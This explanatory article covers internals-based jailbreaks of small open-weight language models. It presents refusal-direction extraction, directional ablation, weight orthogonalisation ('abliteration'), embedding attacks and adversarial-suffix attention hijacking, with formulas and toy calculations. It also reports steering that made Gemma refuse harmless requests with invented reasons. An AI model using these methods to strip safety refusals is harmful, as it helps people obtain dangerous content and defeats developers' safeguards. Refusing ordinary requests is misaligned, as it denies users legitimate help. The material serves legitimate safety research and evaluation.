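# Internals-based jailbreaks of small open-weight language models: embedding attacks, activation interventions and the elicitation of suppressed behaviour

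## What access to a model's internals makes possible

An open-weight language model is one whose trained parameters, or weights, anyone can download. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes the term from "open source" because most such releases leave out the training data and code. The weights are still enough to run the model, and whoever runs it can read and change every number it computes while producing an answer. An internals-based jailbreak uses that access to get a chat model past its refusals by altering vectors or matrices inside the network, whereas an ordinary jailbreak rewords the request. The same methods can bring out knowledge that a developer trained the model to withhold.

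A company that keeps its weights on its own servers can put filters around the model, watch for abuse and withdraw a bad version. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien et al., 2026) explains that these protections fail after an open release because users can switch the filters off, nobody monitors private copies, and nobody can recall them. When outside testers found an April 2025 update of GPT-4o excessively sycophantic, OpenAI went back to the previous version. It can't do that with gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model with more than 3 million downloads a month. The only protection left is what the developer trained into the weights, which for most chat models is a tendency to refuse certain requests.

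### One request, step by step

For example, a user might ask a 1.1-billion-parameter chat model from 2023, "What is the capital of Canada?" *Benchmarking the Benchmarks* (2026) lists the model as having 22 layers, vectors of 2,048 numbers and a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens (words or pieces of words).

Software first wraps the question in a chat template, a fixed pattern of markers that shows where the user's message begins and ends and where the reply should start, then splits the whole text into tokens. Hugging Face's guide *Chat templates* stresses that a chat model still only continues a sequence of tokens. The marker that opens the assistant's turn prompts the model to answer; without it, some models continue the user's message instead. Whoever runs the model can also write the first words of the reply and let the model continue from there. This is called prefilling, and it has ordinary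 uses, such as forcing an answer into a particular data format.

The model then looks up each token's row in the embedding matrix, which here has 32,000 rows of 2,048 numbers. That row is the token's embedding. From here until the output, the model computes with vectors rather than text.

Every token position has a running vector, the residual stream, which starts out as the embedding. Each layer adds to it twice. In the notation of Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*:

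$$\tilde{x}_i^{(l)} = x_i^{(l)} + \mathrm{Attn}^{(l)}\big(x_{1:i}^{(l)}\big), \qquad x_i^{(l+1)} = \tilde{x}_i^{(l)} + \mathrm{MLP}^{(l)}\big(\tilde{x}_i^{(l)}\big)$$

Here $i$ is the token position and $l$ is the layer. At the start of layer $l$, the vector at position $i$ is $x_i^{(l)}$, and the vectors at positions 1 to $i$ are $x_{1:i}^{(l)}$. $\mathrm{Attn}^{(l)}$ is the output of the layer's attention block, $\tilde{x}_i^{(l)}$ is the vector halfway through the layer, and $\mathrm{MLP}^{(l)}$ is the output of the second block, the multilayer perceptron. The equations leave out the encoding of word order and the normalisation that rescales a vector before each block.

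Attention moves information between positions. An attention head computes weights for the current and earlier positions, then uses them to take a weighted sum of transformed copies of the vectors at those positions. This is how information about "capital" and "Canada" can reach the last position, where the answer begins. The MLP works on one position at a time. It multiplies the vector by one matrix, applies a nonlinear function to the results (5,632 numbers in this model) and multiplies by a second matrix to get back to 2,048 numbers. *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues, 2024) describes a common interpretation of the MLP as a memory, in which the first matrix detects patterns and the second holds what to add when a pattern is present.

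*A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) introduced this way of looking at the network. The residual stream is the embedding plus everything the layers have added so far, so after 22 layers it is a sum of 45 terms. Information stays in it unless a later layer cancels it. This additivity is a large part of why the interventions can be so simple, since subtraction can remove something that was added to the stream.

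At the end, the model multiplies the last position's vector by the unembedding matrix, which gives one score for each of the 32,000 tokens. The softmax function turns the scores into probabilities by exponentiating each one and dividing by the sum of the exponentials. The software picks a token, appends it to the text and runs the model again for the next one.

A toy version with three-number vectors and a single layer shows the arithmetic. Suppose the last position starts at (1, 0, 2), attention adds (0.5, 1, 0) and the MLP adds (0, −1, 1). The result is (1.5, 0, 3). If these numbers are the scores for "Toronto", "Sorry" and "Ottawa", in that order, the softmax gives "Ottawa" a probability of about 79%.

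### How safety training produces a refusal

After pretraining on a large body of text, a model continues a harmful request much as it would any other text. Developers then fine-tune it, training it further on a smaller, chosen set of examples. In supervised fine-tuning, the examples pair harmful requests with refusals, and training raises the probability of each token in the refusal. Direct preference optimisation uses a refusal and a harmful answer to the same request, and raises the probability of the refusal relative to that of the harmful answer. Reinforcement learning from human feedback rewards the kind of response that human raters prefer.

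All of these methods train on whole responses, yet most of the change falls on the first few tokens. In *When Autoregressive Consistency Hurts Safety Alignment*, Lyu, Cai and colleagues (2026) argue that this happens because once a reply begins with "Sorry, I cannot", even the model from before safety training will probably finish the refusal, which leaves little for training to change in the later tokens. They checked this on 256 harmful instructions, each paired with a refusal and a harmful answer. In the base versions of Meta's Llama-2-7B and Llama-3.1-8B, the probability of the next token rose sharply after the opening positions for both kinds of answer. Their proof assumes that these later probabilities are close to 1, but the measured ones were nearer one half, so the theorem describes an idealised case.

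The training data have the same effect. *Refuse Whenever You Feel Unsafe* (2024) points out that phrases like "I apologize" nearly always come at the start of the safe responses, so a model gets very little training in refusing partway through a response. In a chat model that does not reason before answering, the choice between refusing and complying therefore occurs at the boundary between the prompt and the reply, as *Where Do Reasoning Models Refuse?* (2025) describes.

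In the toy model, safety training might change the weights so that, for certain requests, a layer adds 4 to the second number. The final vector becomes (1.5, 4, 3), which gives "Sorry" a probability of about 69% and "Ottawa" about 25%, so the model refuses. The third number, which corresponds to "Ottawa", is unchanged. Real models do not assign one word to each coordinate, but Arditi and colleagues found a direction in activation space, the refusal direction, that has roughly the same role as the second number here.

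### Suppressed and removed knowledge

A refusal is weak evidence that a model lacks the answer. In *Forcing a Letter Suppresses Refusal*, Epifantsev, Antipova and colleagues (2026) tested this on WMDP, a set of 3,668 multiple-choice questions about hazardous biology, chemistry and cybersecurity. They removed the answer options and put each question to Llama-3.1-8B ten times and to Qwen3-8B eight times. Both models refused some of the questions, but almost never refused when the options were restored. They then answered the previously refused questions correctly about as often as the others. Picking one of four options is easier than producing an answer, and models can sometimes guess from the options alone. Still, if refusals reflected gaps in knowledge, accuracy should have been lower on the refused questions.

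Proud and Fram (2026) ran a harmless version of the experiment in *Selective Capability Removal in Open-Weight Models*. They trained two copies of Qwen3-8B to refuse geography questions, and to name a wrong place if someone removed the refusal. Both copies refused all 159 test questions. They then had a much smaller model propose candidate answers, such as Toronto, Vancouver and Ottawa for the capital of Canada, and asked the refusing models for a yes or no on each. When the true answer was among the candidates, it ranked first 90.8% of the time, compared with 96.2% for the untouched model, which is good evidence that the facts were still there. Over all 159 questions, however, the method scored 83.7%, while a majority vote of the small model's own proposals scored 85.2%, so the experiment is poor evidence that an attacker gained anything.

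Knowledge is suppressed when the model still holds it but another mechanism keeps it out of the answers. It is removed when no question format or change to the network can bring it back, short of teaching the model the facts again. *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense* (2026), a survey of unlearning (training meant to remove particular knowledge), describes a middle stage in which the knowledge is weaker but partly recoverable. Only full removal would stop someone with the weights from recovering the knowledge, and the survey describes full removal as an open challenge.

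Many methods suppress knowledge without trying to remove it. *SoK* (2025), another survey, notes that true removal often means modifying all of a model's parameters and is hard to guarantee, so developers settle for suppression, which can act on the input, the hidden vectors or the output scores. Training a model to reply "I don't know" also counts as suppression, according to *Position* (2026), a paper on the overuse of the word "unlearning". The difficulty of removal starts in pretraining, when models acquire most of their knowledge. Casper and colleagues review evidence that this knowledge is hard to remove later.

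### Where someone with the weights can intervene

The walk through the network passed three places where a person can step in.

The first is the input embeddings. The software normally looks up a vector for each token, but a person with access to the model can give the first layer any vectors they choose. The vocabulary has only 32,000 token vectors, while the space around them is continuous, so an embedding attack can use the model's gradients to find small changes to a vector that make a chosen reply more likely.

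A few lines of code can also change the activations while the model runs, by adding a vector to the residual stream, subtracting one or replacing the stream at any layer. In the toy model, setting the second number back to 0 restores "Ottawa".

A person can also edit the weight matrices so that no layer ever adds anything to the second number. Arditi and colleagues show that, for their method, such an edit is mathematically equivalent to correcting the activations during every run. The edited model, however, is an ordinary file that others can download and use without special code.

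*Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities* (Che, Casper and colleagues, 2025) uses the term "model tampering" for changes to a model's internal vectors or weights, including embedding attacks. Users can't submit an embedding attack to a service that accepts only text, even though the attack may look like an unusual prompt.

| Method | What changes | Access it takes | Does the change last? |
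|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt-based jailbreak | The text | Sending text is enough | No |
| Embedding attack | The input vectors | The weights | No |
| Activation intervention | The residual stream during a run | The weights | No |
| Direct weight edit | Selected matrices, by a formula | The weights | Yes |
| Fine-tuning | The weights, by further training | The weights, or a provider's fine-tuning service | Yes |

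A prompt-based jailbreak has to work through real tokens, and there are too many combinations to search. With a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, there are about 10⁹⁰ possible 20-token strings. Che and colleagues note that, for modern tokenisers generally, the number of such strings is far greater than the number of particles in the known universe. Testing a model with prompts alone therefore gives only a lower limit on how badly it can behave. Some attacks combine prompts with access to internals, using a model's gradients to find a string of ordinary tokens. *Can Open Be Too Open?* (2026) cites work in which attacks developed with access to one model's weights also succeeded on other models, sometimes unrelated ones.

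Fine-tuning, the older way to strip safeguards, requires a training run but little data. *Beyond Safe Data* (2026) cites experiments in which ten adversarial examples were enough. The weight edit of Arditi and colleagues needs no gradient-based training and no harmful answers. This difference matters when building defences. *Open-Weight LLM Fine-Tuning Defenses are Susceptible to Simple Attacks* (2026) examines two safeguards designed to withstand harmful fine-tuning, and notes that earlier work had never tried direct edits or prefilling against them.

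### Why the models are small

Most of these experiments use models of about 1 to 30 billion parameters, mainly because of memory limits. For its open-weight Gemma 4 family, Google lists 26.7 GB to load the 12-billion-parameter model at 16-bit precision and 69.9 GB for the 31-billion-parameter model. Google's *Gemma 4* announcement says the larger model fits on a single 80 GB graphics processor (GPU). Google's memory figures cover only the weights. Processing long texts takes more memory, and fine-tuning takes far more.

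These experiments can also take a lot of computing time. In *TamperBench*, Hossain, Kowal and colleagues (2026) tested 21 open-weight models against nine attacks and searched 40 settings for each pairing, about 7,500 runs in total. Measuring a model's internals in detail can require substantial computation even when the model is tiny. The analysis in *Prompt Geometry* (2026) took about five GPU-hours on a model with 0.6 billion parameters and would be infeasible on the largest models. The study leaves open whether its findings apply to those models, and the same uncertainty affects much of the research on small models.

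Public weights also let other people repeat an experiment on the same model. Che and colleagues released 64 models they had trained to unlearn dual-use biology, so that others could attack the same targets. Tse and colleagues note, however, that nobody can reproduce a model's training without the data and the training code.

### Misuse and testing

Some people who want to remove a model's safeguards have harmful aims. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) judges safeguards much easier to remove from open-weight models than from closed ones, and expects the danger to come from highly motivated actors, since many users lack the skill or incentive to remove them. However, Casper and colleagues count thousands of open-weight text models fine-tuned specifically to disable safeguards, and a person can download one of these without knowing how to remove safeguards.

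Before a model's release, researchers and evaluators use the same interventions to find out what it could do if someone tampered with it. Che and colleagues note, however, that Meta's reported safety testing of Llama 2 and Llama 3, both open-weight releases, did not include tampering. They also consider tampering tests useful for closed models, because in their experiments the success of some tampering attacks predicted how well unfamiliar prompt attacks would work.

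Both uses depend on knowing whether an attack worked. The attack success rate is the share of test requests on which an attack is judged to have worked. A judge model is a language model that scores another model's answers, and the success rate is only as accurate as those scores. Hossain and colleagues used the judge StrongREJECT, which grades each answer from 0 to 1 for how fully and convincingly it complies with a harmful request. They discarded any attack that lowered a model's score on a general knowledge and reasoning test by more than a tenth. Even so, on each of the 21 models, including five with added defences, at least one attack raised the average grade above 0.74.

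## Finding and removing a refusal direction

"Abliterating" open-weight models, or editing their weights to remove refusals, grew out of a method that Arditi and colleagues presented at NeurIPS 2024. They found a refusal direction in each of 13 chat models. Erasing that direction from the residual stream stopped the models from refusing most harmful requests, and adding it made them refuse harmless ones.

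*Refusal in LLMs is mediated by a single direction*, the team's preview post of April 2024, describes how they first searched for a "refusal circuit", the particular attention heads and neurons that produce a refusal. They found the rough outlines of one but learned little from it. They then tried a simpler hypothesis, that many different harmful requests produce the same feature in the residual stream and that this feature leads the model to refuse. If so, erasing the feature should block refusal, and injecting it should cause it.

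Steering a model by adding a vector to its activations was already an established technique. *Steering Language Models With Activation Engineering* (Turner, Thiergart and colleagues, 2023) computed such a vector from a single pair of prompts, such as "Love" and "Hate", by subtracting one prompt's activations from the other's. Adding a wedding vector at the best layer made GPT-2-XL (1.5 billion parameters) bring up weddings in more than 90% of its continuations, up from about 2%.

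Because a single pair gives a noisy vector, *Steering Llama 2 via Contrastive Activation Addition* (Panickssery, Gabrieli and colleagues, 2023) averaged over many pairs. Refusal was one of the seven behaviours tested. Both halves of a pair contained the same multiple-choice question, one followed by the letter of the refusing answer and the other by the letter of the complying answer. In the 13-billion-parameter Llama 2 chat model, subtracting the refusal vector lowered the average probability of the refusing answer from 0.78 to 0.56, and adding it raised the probability to 0.86. However, the choice of a letter is much easier to influence than a written reply, and the preview post notes that this kind of steering had not overcome the model's refusals in open-ended answers.

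### From two sets of prompts to one vector

The method starts with a set of harmful instructions and a set of harmless ones. Arditi and colleagues took the harmful instructions from existing safety test sets and the harmless ones from Alpaca, a collection of everyday tasks. They used 128 instructions from each set to compute candidate vectors and another 32 to choose among the candidates. They removed any overlap with the requests in their final tests.

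They ran the model on every instruction and recorded the residual stream at the template tokens that come after the instruction and before the reply. By then the model has processed the whole request but has not written anything. For each layer $l$ and each of these positions $i$, they computed two averages and subtracted one from the other:

$$\mu_i^{(l)} = \frac{1}{|D_{\text{harmful}}|}\sum_{t \in D_{\text{harmful}}} x_i^{(l)}(t), \qquad \nu_i^{(l)} = \frac{1}{|D_{\text{harmless}}|}\sum_{t \in D_{\text{harmless}}} x_i^{(l)}(t), \qquad r_i^{(l)} = \mu_i^{(l)} - \nu_i^{(l)}$$

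Here $t$ is an instruction, $x_i^{(l)}(t)$ is the vector that the model computes for it, and $|D|$ is the number of instructions in a set. The difference in means, $r_i^{(l)}$, points from the average vector for harmless instructions to the average vector for harmful ones, and its length is the distance between them.

Averaging cancels most of what varies from one request to the next, such as the topic, but not what differs systematically between the two sets. If the harmful instructions were shorter, for instance, some of the difference in means would reflect length.

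Harmful prompts and refused prompts also differ, although they mostly coincide in a well-trained chat model. Epifantsev and colleagues, who were still using the same formulas in November 2026, sorted their prompts by whether the model had refused them. This makes the contrast closer to refusal itself, but it requires a model that refuses some prompts and answers others.

The calculation produces many vectors. A model with 22 layers and five template tokens after the instruction would have 110 candidates. To compare them quickly, Arditi and colleagues looked only at the first token of the reply. They added up the probabilities of tokens that typically open a refusal, such as the "I" of "I cannot", to get a total $p$, and used the log-odds:

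$$\log\frac{p}{1-p}$$

This number is positive when a refusal opening is more likely than not. The team chose the candidate whose removal lowered it most on the harmful validation instructions, subject to some further conditions. Adding the vector had to make refusal openings likely on harmless instructions. Removing it had to leave the next-token probabilities for harmless instructions almost unchanged, which the team checked with the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how much two probability distributions differ.

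They also excluded the last layers, where the stream is already close to being output and a vector might only encode the word "I". Suppressing that word would lower the score but reveal little about refusal.

This search relies on several rules of thumb. Arditi and colleagues acknowledge that it is probably not the best way to extract a direction, and present their result as proof that such a direction exists. The search produces one vector $r$ for the whole model, along with the unit vector $\hat{r} = r/\lVert r \rVert$.

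### Adding the vector and ablating it

Activation addition puts the whole vector into the stream:

$$x_i^{(l)\prime} = x_i^{(l)} + r$$

The team did this at every token position, but only at the layer the vector came from.

Directional ablation removes whatever part of the stream lies along the direction:

$$x' = x - \hat{r}\,\hat{r}^{\top}x$$

The product $\hat{r}^{\top}x$ is a single number, the component of $x$ along $\hat{r}$. The formula multiplies this number by $\hat{r}$ to get a vector, then subtracts that vector from $x$. The team applied this at every token position and in every layer, before the attention block and again before the MLP. If they had ablated the direction at only one layer, a later layer could have written it back.

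A toy example with three-number vectors shows the difference between the two operations. Suppose the harmful prompts have a mean of (4, 3, 1) and the harmless ones a mean of (1, −1, 1). Subtracting the harmless mean from the harmful one gives r = (3, 4, 0), which has length √(9 + 16) = 5, so the unit vector is (0.6, 0.8, 0).

Suppose a new harmful request produces the vector (5, 5, 2). Its component along the direction is 0.6 × 5 + 0.8 × 5 + 0 × 2 = 7. Ablation subtracts 7 × (0.6, 0.8, 0) = (4.2, 5.6, 0) and leaves (0.8, −0.6, 2), whose component is 0.6 × 0.8 − 0.8 × 0.6 = 0. Adding r to the original vector instead gives (8, 9, 2), whose component is 12. The table also shows what the operations do to a typical harmless prompt, represented by the harmless mean.

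| Starting vector | Operation | Result | Component along the direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| (5, 5, 2), harmful request | None | (5, 5, 2) | 7 |
| (5, 5, 2), harmful request | Ablate | (0.8, −0.6, 2) | 0 |
| (5, 5, 2), harmful request | Add r | (8, 9, 2) | 12 |
| (5, 5, 2), harmful request | Subtract r | (2, 1, 2) | 2 |
| (1, −1, 1), harmless mean | None | (1, −1, 1) | −0.2 |
| (1, −1, 1), harmless mean | Ablate | (1.12, −0.84, 1) | 0 |
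| (1, −1, 1), harmless mean | Add r | (4, 3, 1) | 4.8 |
| (1, −1, 1), harmless mean | Subtract r | (−2, −5, 1) | −5.2 |

The third number never changes, because r has a zero there. More generally, both operations change the activation only along the one direction and leave the rest unchanged, which in a real model means all but one of some thousands of dimensions. Adding r to the harmless mean gives exactly the harmful mean, so at that layer the typical harmless prompt now looks like the typical harmful one.

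The table also suggests why the team did not just subtract r to get past refusals. Subtraction moves every vector by 5, which leaves the strongly harmful request with a component of 2 and the harmless prompt at −5.2, far from any value in either set. Ablation moves each vector only by the size of its own component along r, so the harmless prompt hardly moves. On real models, Arditi and colleagues found that subtraction also got past refusals but raised the prediction error on harmless text more than ablation did.

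Harmless prompts in the example have a mean component of −0.2 along the direction, so zero is not quite the normal value for them either. *Robust LLM safeguarding via refusal feature adversarial training* (2024) uses a variant that ablates the direction and then adds back the average harmless component, which gives (0.68, −0.76, 2) in the example. The adjustment is tiny here, but it would matter in a model where harmless prompts have components far from zero.

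### Writing the change into the weights

To get the same effect from the weights alone, Arditi and colleagues edit each matrix that writes to the residual stream:

$$W' = W - \hat{r}\,\hat{r}^{\top}W$$

They call this weight orthogonalisation, because it puts every column of the matrix at right angles to the direction. For example, the column (5, 0, 1) has a component of 3 along (0.6, 0.8, 0), and the edit replaces it with (3.2, −2.4, 1), whose component is 0. The matrix's output to the stream is a weighted sum of its columns, so after the edit it has no component along the direction either.

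The matrices to edit are the embedding matrix and, in each layer, the attention block's output matrix and the MLP's second matrix. A model with 22 layers has 45 of these, one for each term in the sum that forms the final residual stream. Some models also have a matrix for word positions, or constant vectors that a block adds to its output, and these need the same edit.

To see that the edit and the run-time ablation are equivalent, compare two copies of a model, one with ablation and one with edited weights. Suppose that at some point both have the same stream $s$, with no component along the direction. The next block reads $s$ and computes the same internal vector $h$ in both copies. In the first copy it writes $Wh$ to the stream, and ablation then cleans up the sum:

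$$(s + Wh) - \hat{r}\,\hat{r}^{\top}(s + Wh) = s + \big(W - \hat{r}\,\hat{r}^{\top}W\big)h = s + W'h$$

The term $\hat{r}\,\hat{r}^{\top}s$ drops out because $s$ has no component along the direction. The right-hand side is what the edited copy computes, so the two still agree after the block. They also agree at the start, since ablating an embedding gives the same vector as looking it up in the edited embedding matrix. The same step applies to every block, so they agree through to the output scores, apart from rounding.

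The method needs only the instructions, with no training on harmful answers. The software runs the model on them, averages some of the activations, and changes the matrices with one formula. The edit only removes what was suppressing answers the model could already give.

The method also saves computation because it doesn't need to compute gradients. Panickssery and colleagues report that their similar averaging method took less than five minutes on one GPU to compute a vector for the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2, while fine-tuning on 1,000 examples took ten minutes on two GPUs.

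The refusal direction may come from pretraining. Arditi and colleagues measured the refusal directions of chat models in the corresponding base models, which had no chat or safety training, and found that the directions already separated harmful instructions from harmless ones. Safety training therefore seems to have attached refusals to an existing feature rather than creating a new one.

In the preview post, the team judged that the method added no new risk of misuse, since cheap fine-tuning could already undo safety training. Neel Nanda, who supervised the project, later commented under the post that he had been wrong to expect little demand. He counted about 5,000 models on Hugging Face with "abliterated" in their names, three with more than 100,000 downloads. He thinks the method spread because it is easier and cheaper than fine-tuning and because other people wrote good software and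 tutorials for it. He still believes that jailbroken open models would have been available without it.

### Results on thirteen chat models

The 13 models came from five families (Qwen, Yi, Gemma, Llama-2 and Llama-3) and ranged from 1.8 billion to 72 billion parameters. Arditi and colleagues tested ablation on JailbreakBench's 100 harmful requests, which cover ten kinds of harm. They searched each reply for stock refusal phrases and used Llama Guard 2, a Meta classifier, to label it safe or unsafe. The models refused nearly all the requests without intervention. Ablating the direction sharply reduced refusals in every model, and the classifier marked many more replies as unsafe.

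Activation addition had the opposite effect, making the model refuse harmless requests. In examples from the preview post, Gemma 7B is asked why gamification matters in education and, with the vector added, replies that gamification is inappropriate for educational purposes and can be harmful. Asked for a list of five books on machine learning, it declines on the grounds that this would be unethical. These refusals are fluent and include invented reasons tailored to the request. A vector that merely disrupted the model would be unlikely to produce them.

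For the weight edit, the team used 159 requests from HarmBench, another public test set, which allowed a comparison with published results for other attacks. HarmBench specifies that each model should run with its default system prompt, a standing instruction that the software places before the user's message. The team tested the models with and without it, and for Llama-2 this made an enormous difference:

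| Edited model | Attack success with system prompt | Attack success without system prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-2 7B | 22.6% | 79.9% |
| Qwen 7B | 79.2% | 74.8% |

In Llama-2 7B, the edit worked on 36 of the 159 requests with the system prompt and on 127 without it. The larger Llama-2 models showed the same kind of gap. In Qwen 7B, the edit worked on seven more requests with the system prompt than without it.

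The wording of the system prompts probably explains much of this. Llama-2's default prompt is long and explicitly tells the model to avoid harmful, unethical or illegal content, while Qwen's says only that the model is a helpful assistant. An edited Llama-2 model can still follow instructions, including the one to avoid harmful content. If this explanation is right, the edit removed the model's trained tendency to refuse but not its ability to refuse when the prompt instructs it to.

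A comparison between attacks has to use the same conditions for all of them, and Llama-2 7B is fairly resistant to the edit when its system prompt is in place. But someone who has downloaded the weights can leave the system prompt out, so 79.9% is the better guide to what that person could get from the model.

On the Qwen models, the weight edit did about as well as GCG (Greedy Coordinate Gradient), an attack that uses gradients to search for a string of tokens to append to a request. In this comparison, GCG needed a new search for each request, whereas the same weight edit was used for all of them.

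One weakness in the evidence is that each of the 13 models comes from a single training run. *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks* (Chang, Kuo and colleagues, 2026) shows that the random seed used in pretraining can change which jailbreak works best. The study compared models of 1 billion parameters that received the same safety training and differed only in that seed. Of 91 jailbreak templates, the same one was the most effective against both models in only 27% of pairs. The study tested jailbreak prompts, not ablation. Ablation reduced refusals in all 13 chat models, so its effect is unlikely to be an accident of one training run, but the success rate for any one model could well differ after another run.

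### What "necessary and sufficient" means here

The two interventions test whether the direction is necessary and sufficient for refusal. It is necessary if removing it stops the model from refusing harmful requests, and sufficient if adding it makes the model refuse a request that it would otherwise answer.

"Necessary" and "sufficient" are used loosely here. If the direction were strictly necessary, ablating it would end all refusals, which seems unlikely given the results for Llama-2 with its system prompt. The evidence supports only the claim that ablation makes refusals much rarer in most of the conditions tested. Sufficiency also depends on the rest of the network, because later layers have to turn the vector into the words of a refusal. How they do this is still largely unknown.

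The tests are also somewhat circular, because the final paper selects a vector for its success at both blocking and causing refusal. The final tests used different requests, so they do show that the effects generalise. The earlier experiments in the preview post are stronger evidence that both effects depend on the same feature. There the team selected the vector only for its ability to block refusal, and it turned out to cause refusal too.

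The preview post gives another argument based on principal component analysis, which finds the directions along which a set of vectors varies most. The first direction alone separated harmful from harmless instructions, and after a certain layer it matched the difference in means. The team took this as strong evidence that refusal is one-dimensional, but it seems weaker than the evidence from the interventions. It shows only that the model represents the two kinds of instruction differently, and a model could do that without using the difference to decide whether to refuse.

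A model may have more than one refusal direction, and *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) reports distinct directions for different categories of refusal. The interventions also do not establish what the direction represents. Arditi and colleagues named the "refusal direction" for its effect on behaviour, and allow that it may represent something like harm or danger, or nothing that a person could easily name.

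### How adversarial suffixes affect the same direction

GCG changes only the text of a request, but the text affects the model's activations. Arditi and colleagues asked whether the nonsense strings GCG finds, called adversarial suffixes, change activations along the refusal direction. They took one suffix that worked for many requests on Qwen 1.8B and compared each harmful instruction alone, with the suffix, and with a random string of the same length. At the last position before the reply, they measured the cosine similarity between the residual stream and the refusal direction. Cosine similarity is the stream vector's component along the direction divided by the vector's length, so it ranges from −1 to 1.

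The similarity was high for the plain instructions and stayed high with the random string. With the adversarial suffix, it fell to about the level of harmless instructions.

The team then looked for the cause in the attention heads. They picked the eight heads that contributed most to the refusal direction on harmful instructions and checked which earlier tokens these heads attended to. The heads attended mainly to the instruction when a random string was appended, but much of their attention moved to the suffix when it was adversarial. They then passed on less information about the harmful request, and so wrote less of the refusal direction into the residual stream. This account fits the measurements well, but the paper acknowledges that it rests on one suffix and one small model.

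Later work with many more suffixes supports both halves of it. In *Toward Understanding the Transferability of Adversarial Suffixes in Large Language Models*, Ball, Hasrati and colleagues (2025) generated 10,000 suffixes for each of four models with 1 billion to 13 billion parameters, and studied when a suffix made for one request also worked on another. They split the effect of a suffix into two parts. The "push" is how much it reduces the component along the refusal direction, and the "orthogonal shift" is how far it moves the activations at right angles to that direction. In the toy example, a suffix that changed (5, 5, 2) to (2, 1, 4) would have a push of 5, because the component falls from 7 to 2, and an orthogonal shift of 2.

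A larger push was associated with a higher chance of success in all four models. In a statistical analysis that combined several factors, the push was the strongest predictor of success in three of the models. In Vicuna 13B, an older model that is easy to jailbreak, how strongly the original request activated the refusal direction mattered more. The orthogonal shift had a smaller effect, positive in two models and negative in the other two.

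These are correlations, and the experimental evidence is weaker. Ball and colleagues changed the GCG search so that it also rewarded suffixes for pushing the activations further from refusal. On the 1-billion-parameter Llama 3.2, this raised the success rate from 1.4% to 2.1% at best, and rewarding the push too heavily made the suffixes worse than those from the original search. A suffix evidently has to do more than move the activations away from refusal.

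The evidence on attention is more directly causal. In *Universal Jailbreak Suffixes Are Strong Attention Hijackers*, Ben-Tov, Geva and Sharif (2025) made 1,200 suffixes for Gemma 2 2B and selected 1,000 successful jailbreaks from the results. When they stopped the template tokens just before the reply from attending to the suffix, almost all the jailbreaks failed. They also copied the attention outputs at those few positions from successful attacks into failed ones, and most of the failed attacks then succeeded.

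Ben-Tov and colleagues also measured how much each part of the prompt contributed to the attention output at the last position. Successful suffixes contributed about 1.5 times as much as other kinds of appended text, including handwritten jailbreaks, and the contribution of the harmful instruction nearly disappeared. Suffixes that worked on more requests tended to contribute more, with a moderate correlation of 0.55 at the layer where the relationship was clearest. They did not establish how this relates to the refusal direction, but a weak refusal signal at the last position is not surprising if hardly any of the instruction reaches it.

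*Representation Engineering* (2023) reported an earlier result that appears to conflict with this. It extracted a direction for harmfulness from Vicuna 13B, using 64 harmful and 64 harmless instructions. With an adversarial suffix attached, the model refused only 16% of harmful instructions, but the direction still distinguished harmful from harmless ones with more than 90% accuracy. By that measure, the model still represented harmful instructions as harmful even when it complied with them.

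The two findings are compatible if the network's recognition of harm is partly separate from its refusal, so that a suffix can suppress refusal while the model still recognises harm. *HARC* (2026) found such a separation with other kinds of jailbreak. Successful prompts that assigned the model a persona suppressed the refusal direction but left the harmfulness direction active. Successful prompts that reworded the request did the reverse, and requests disguised as computer code suppressed both. The study left out gradient-based suffixes, so it does not settle what happened in Vicuna. However, the reworded prompts succeeded while the refusal direction was still active, which is evidence against the argument in *Robust LLM safeguarding via refusal feature adversarial training*, based on a comparison of four attacks, that jailbreaks in general work by removing that direction.

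## What the refusal direction represents and whether there is only one

Arditi and colleagues attributed refusal to "a single direction" in the title of their paper, and later studies disagree about whether there is only one. Wang, Miehling and colleagues (2026) tested two more chat models in *On the Steering Dimensionality of Refusal in Language Models* and again found that one direction is enough to control safety refusals. Other teams have found many directions that control refusal, arranged in cones, clusters or subspaces.

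Part of the disagreement is about what "a single direction" means. It could mean that one vector is enough to switch refusal on and off, that no other vector would work, or that the model represents refusal along only one dimension. A toy model shows how one vector can be enough even though others work too.

Suppose a harmful request puts about 4 into each of the first two numbers of the residual stream, a harmless request puts 0 into both, and the model refuses when the two numbers add up to more than 5. Ablating either (1, 0, 0) or (0, 1, 0) leaves a total of about 4, so the model complies with the harmful request. Adding 6 to either number makes it refuse a harmless one. The difference in means, (4, 4, 0), also works both ways: ablating it prevents refusal and adding it causes refusal. Testing only that vector would show that it controls refusal, but not that it is the only vector that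 does.

### Cones of refusal directions

Wollschläger, Elstner and colleagues (2025), in *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models*, looked for refusal directions by training vectors instead of averaging activations. They defined a refusal direction by two effects. Adding more of it makes refusal steadily more likely, and ablating it makes the model answer harmful requests it used to refuse, without changing how it handles harmless ones.

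They turned this definition into a training objective with three terms. The first rewards refusals of harmless requests when the vector is added, and the second rewards answers to harmful requests when it is ablated. The third penalises any change ablation makes to the model's output on harmless requests. Training starts from a random vector and leaves the model's weights fixed. On Gemma 2, Qwen2.5 and Llama 3 models, the trained vectors did about as well as the difference in means under ablation, and better on average under subtraction.

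The team then trained several vectors together to define a concept cone, a region in which every direction has to meet the definition:

$$\mathcal{R}_N = \Big\{\sum_{i=1}^{N} \lambda_i b_i \;\Big|\; \lambda_i \ge 0\Big\} \setminus \{0\}$$

The basis vectors $b_1, \dots, b_N$ have length 1 and are at right angles to one another, and the non-negative numbers $\lambda_i$ set how much of each to include. With (1, 0, 0) and (0, 1, 0) as the basis, the cone is the quarter-plane between them, which contains (0.6, 0.8, 0) but not (0.6, −0.8, 0). In the toy model, adding (0.6, −0.8, 0) would raise the first coordinate and lower the second, so it would not cause a refusal.

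During training, the team applied the same objective to the basis vectors and to random mixtures of them. They found cones with several dimensions, each containing infinitely many refusal directions.

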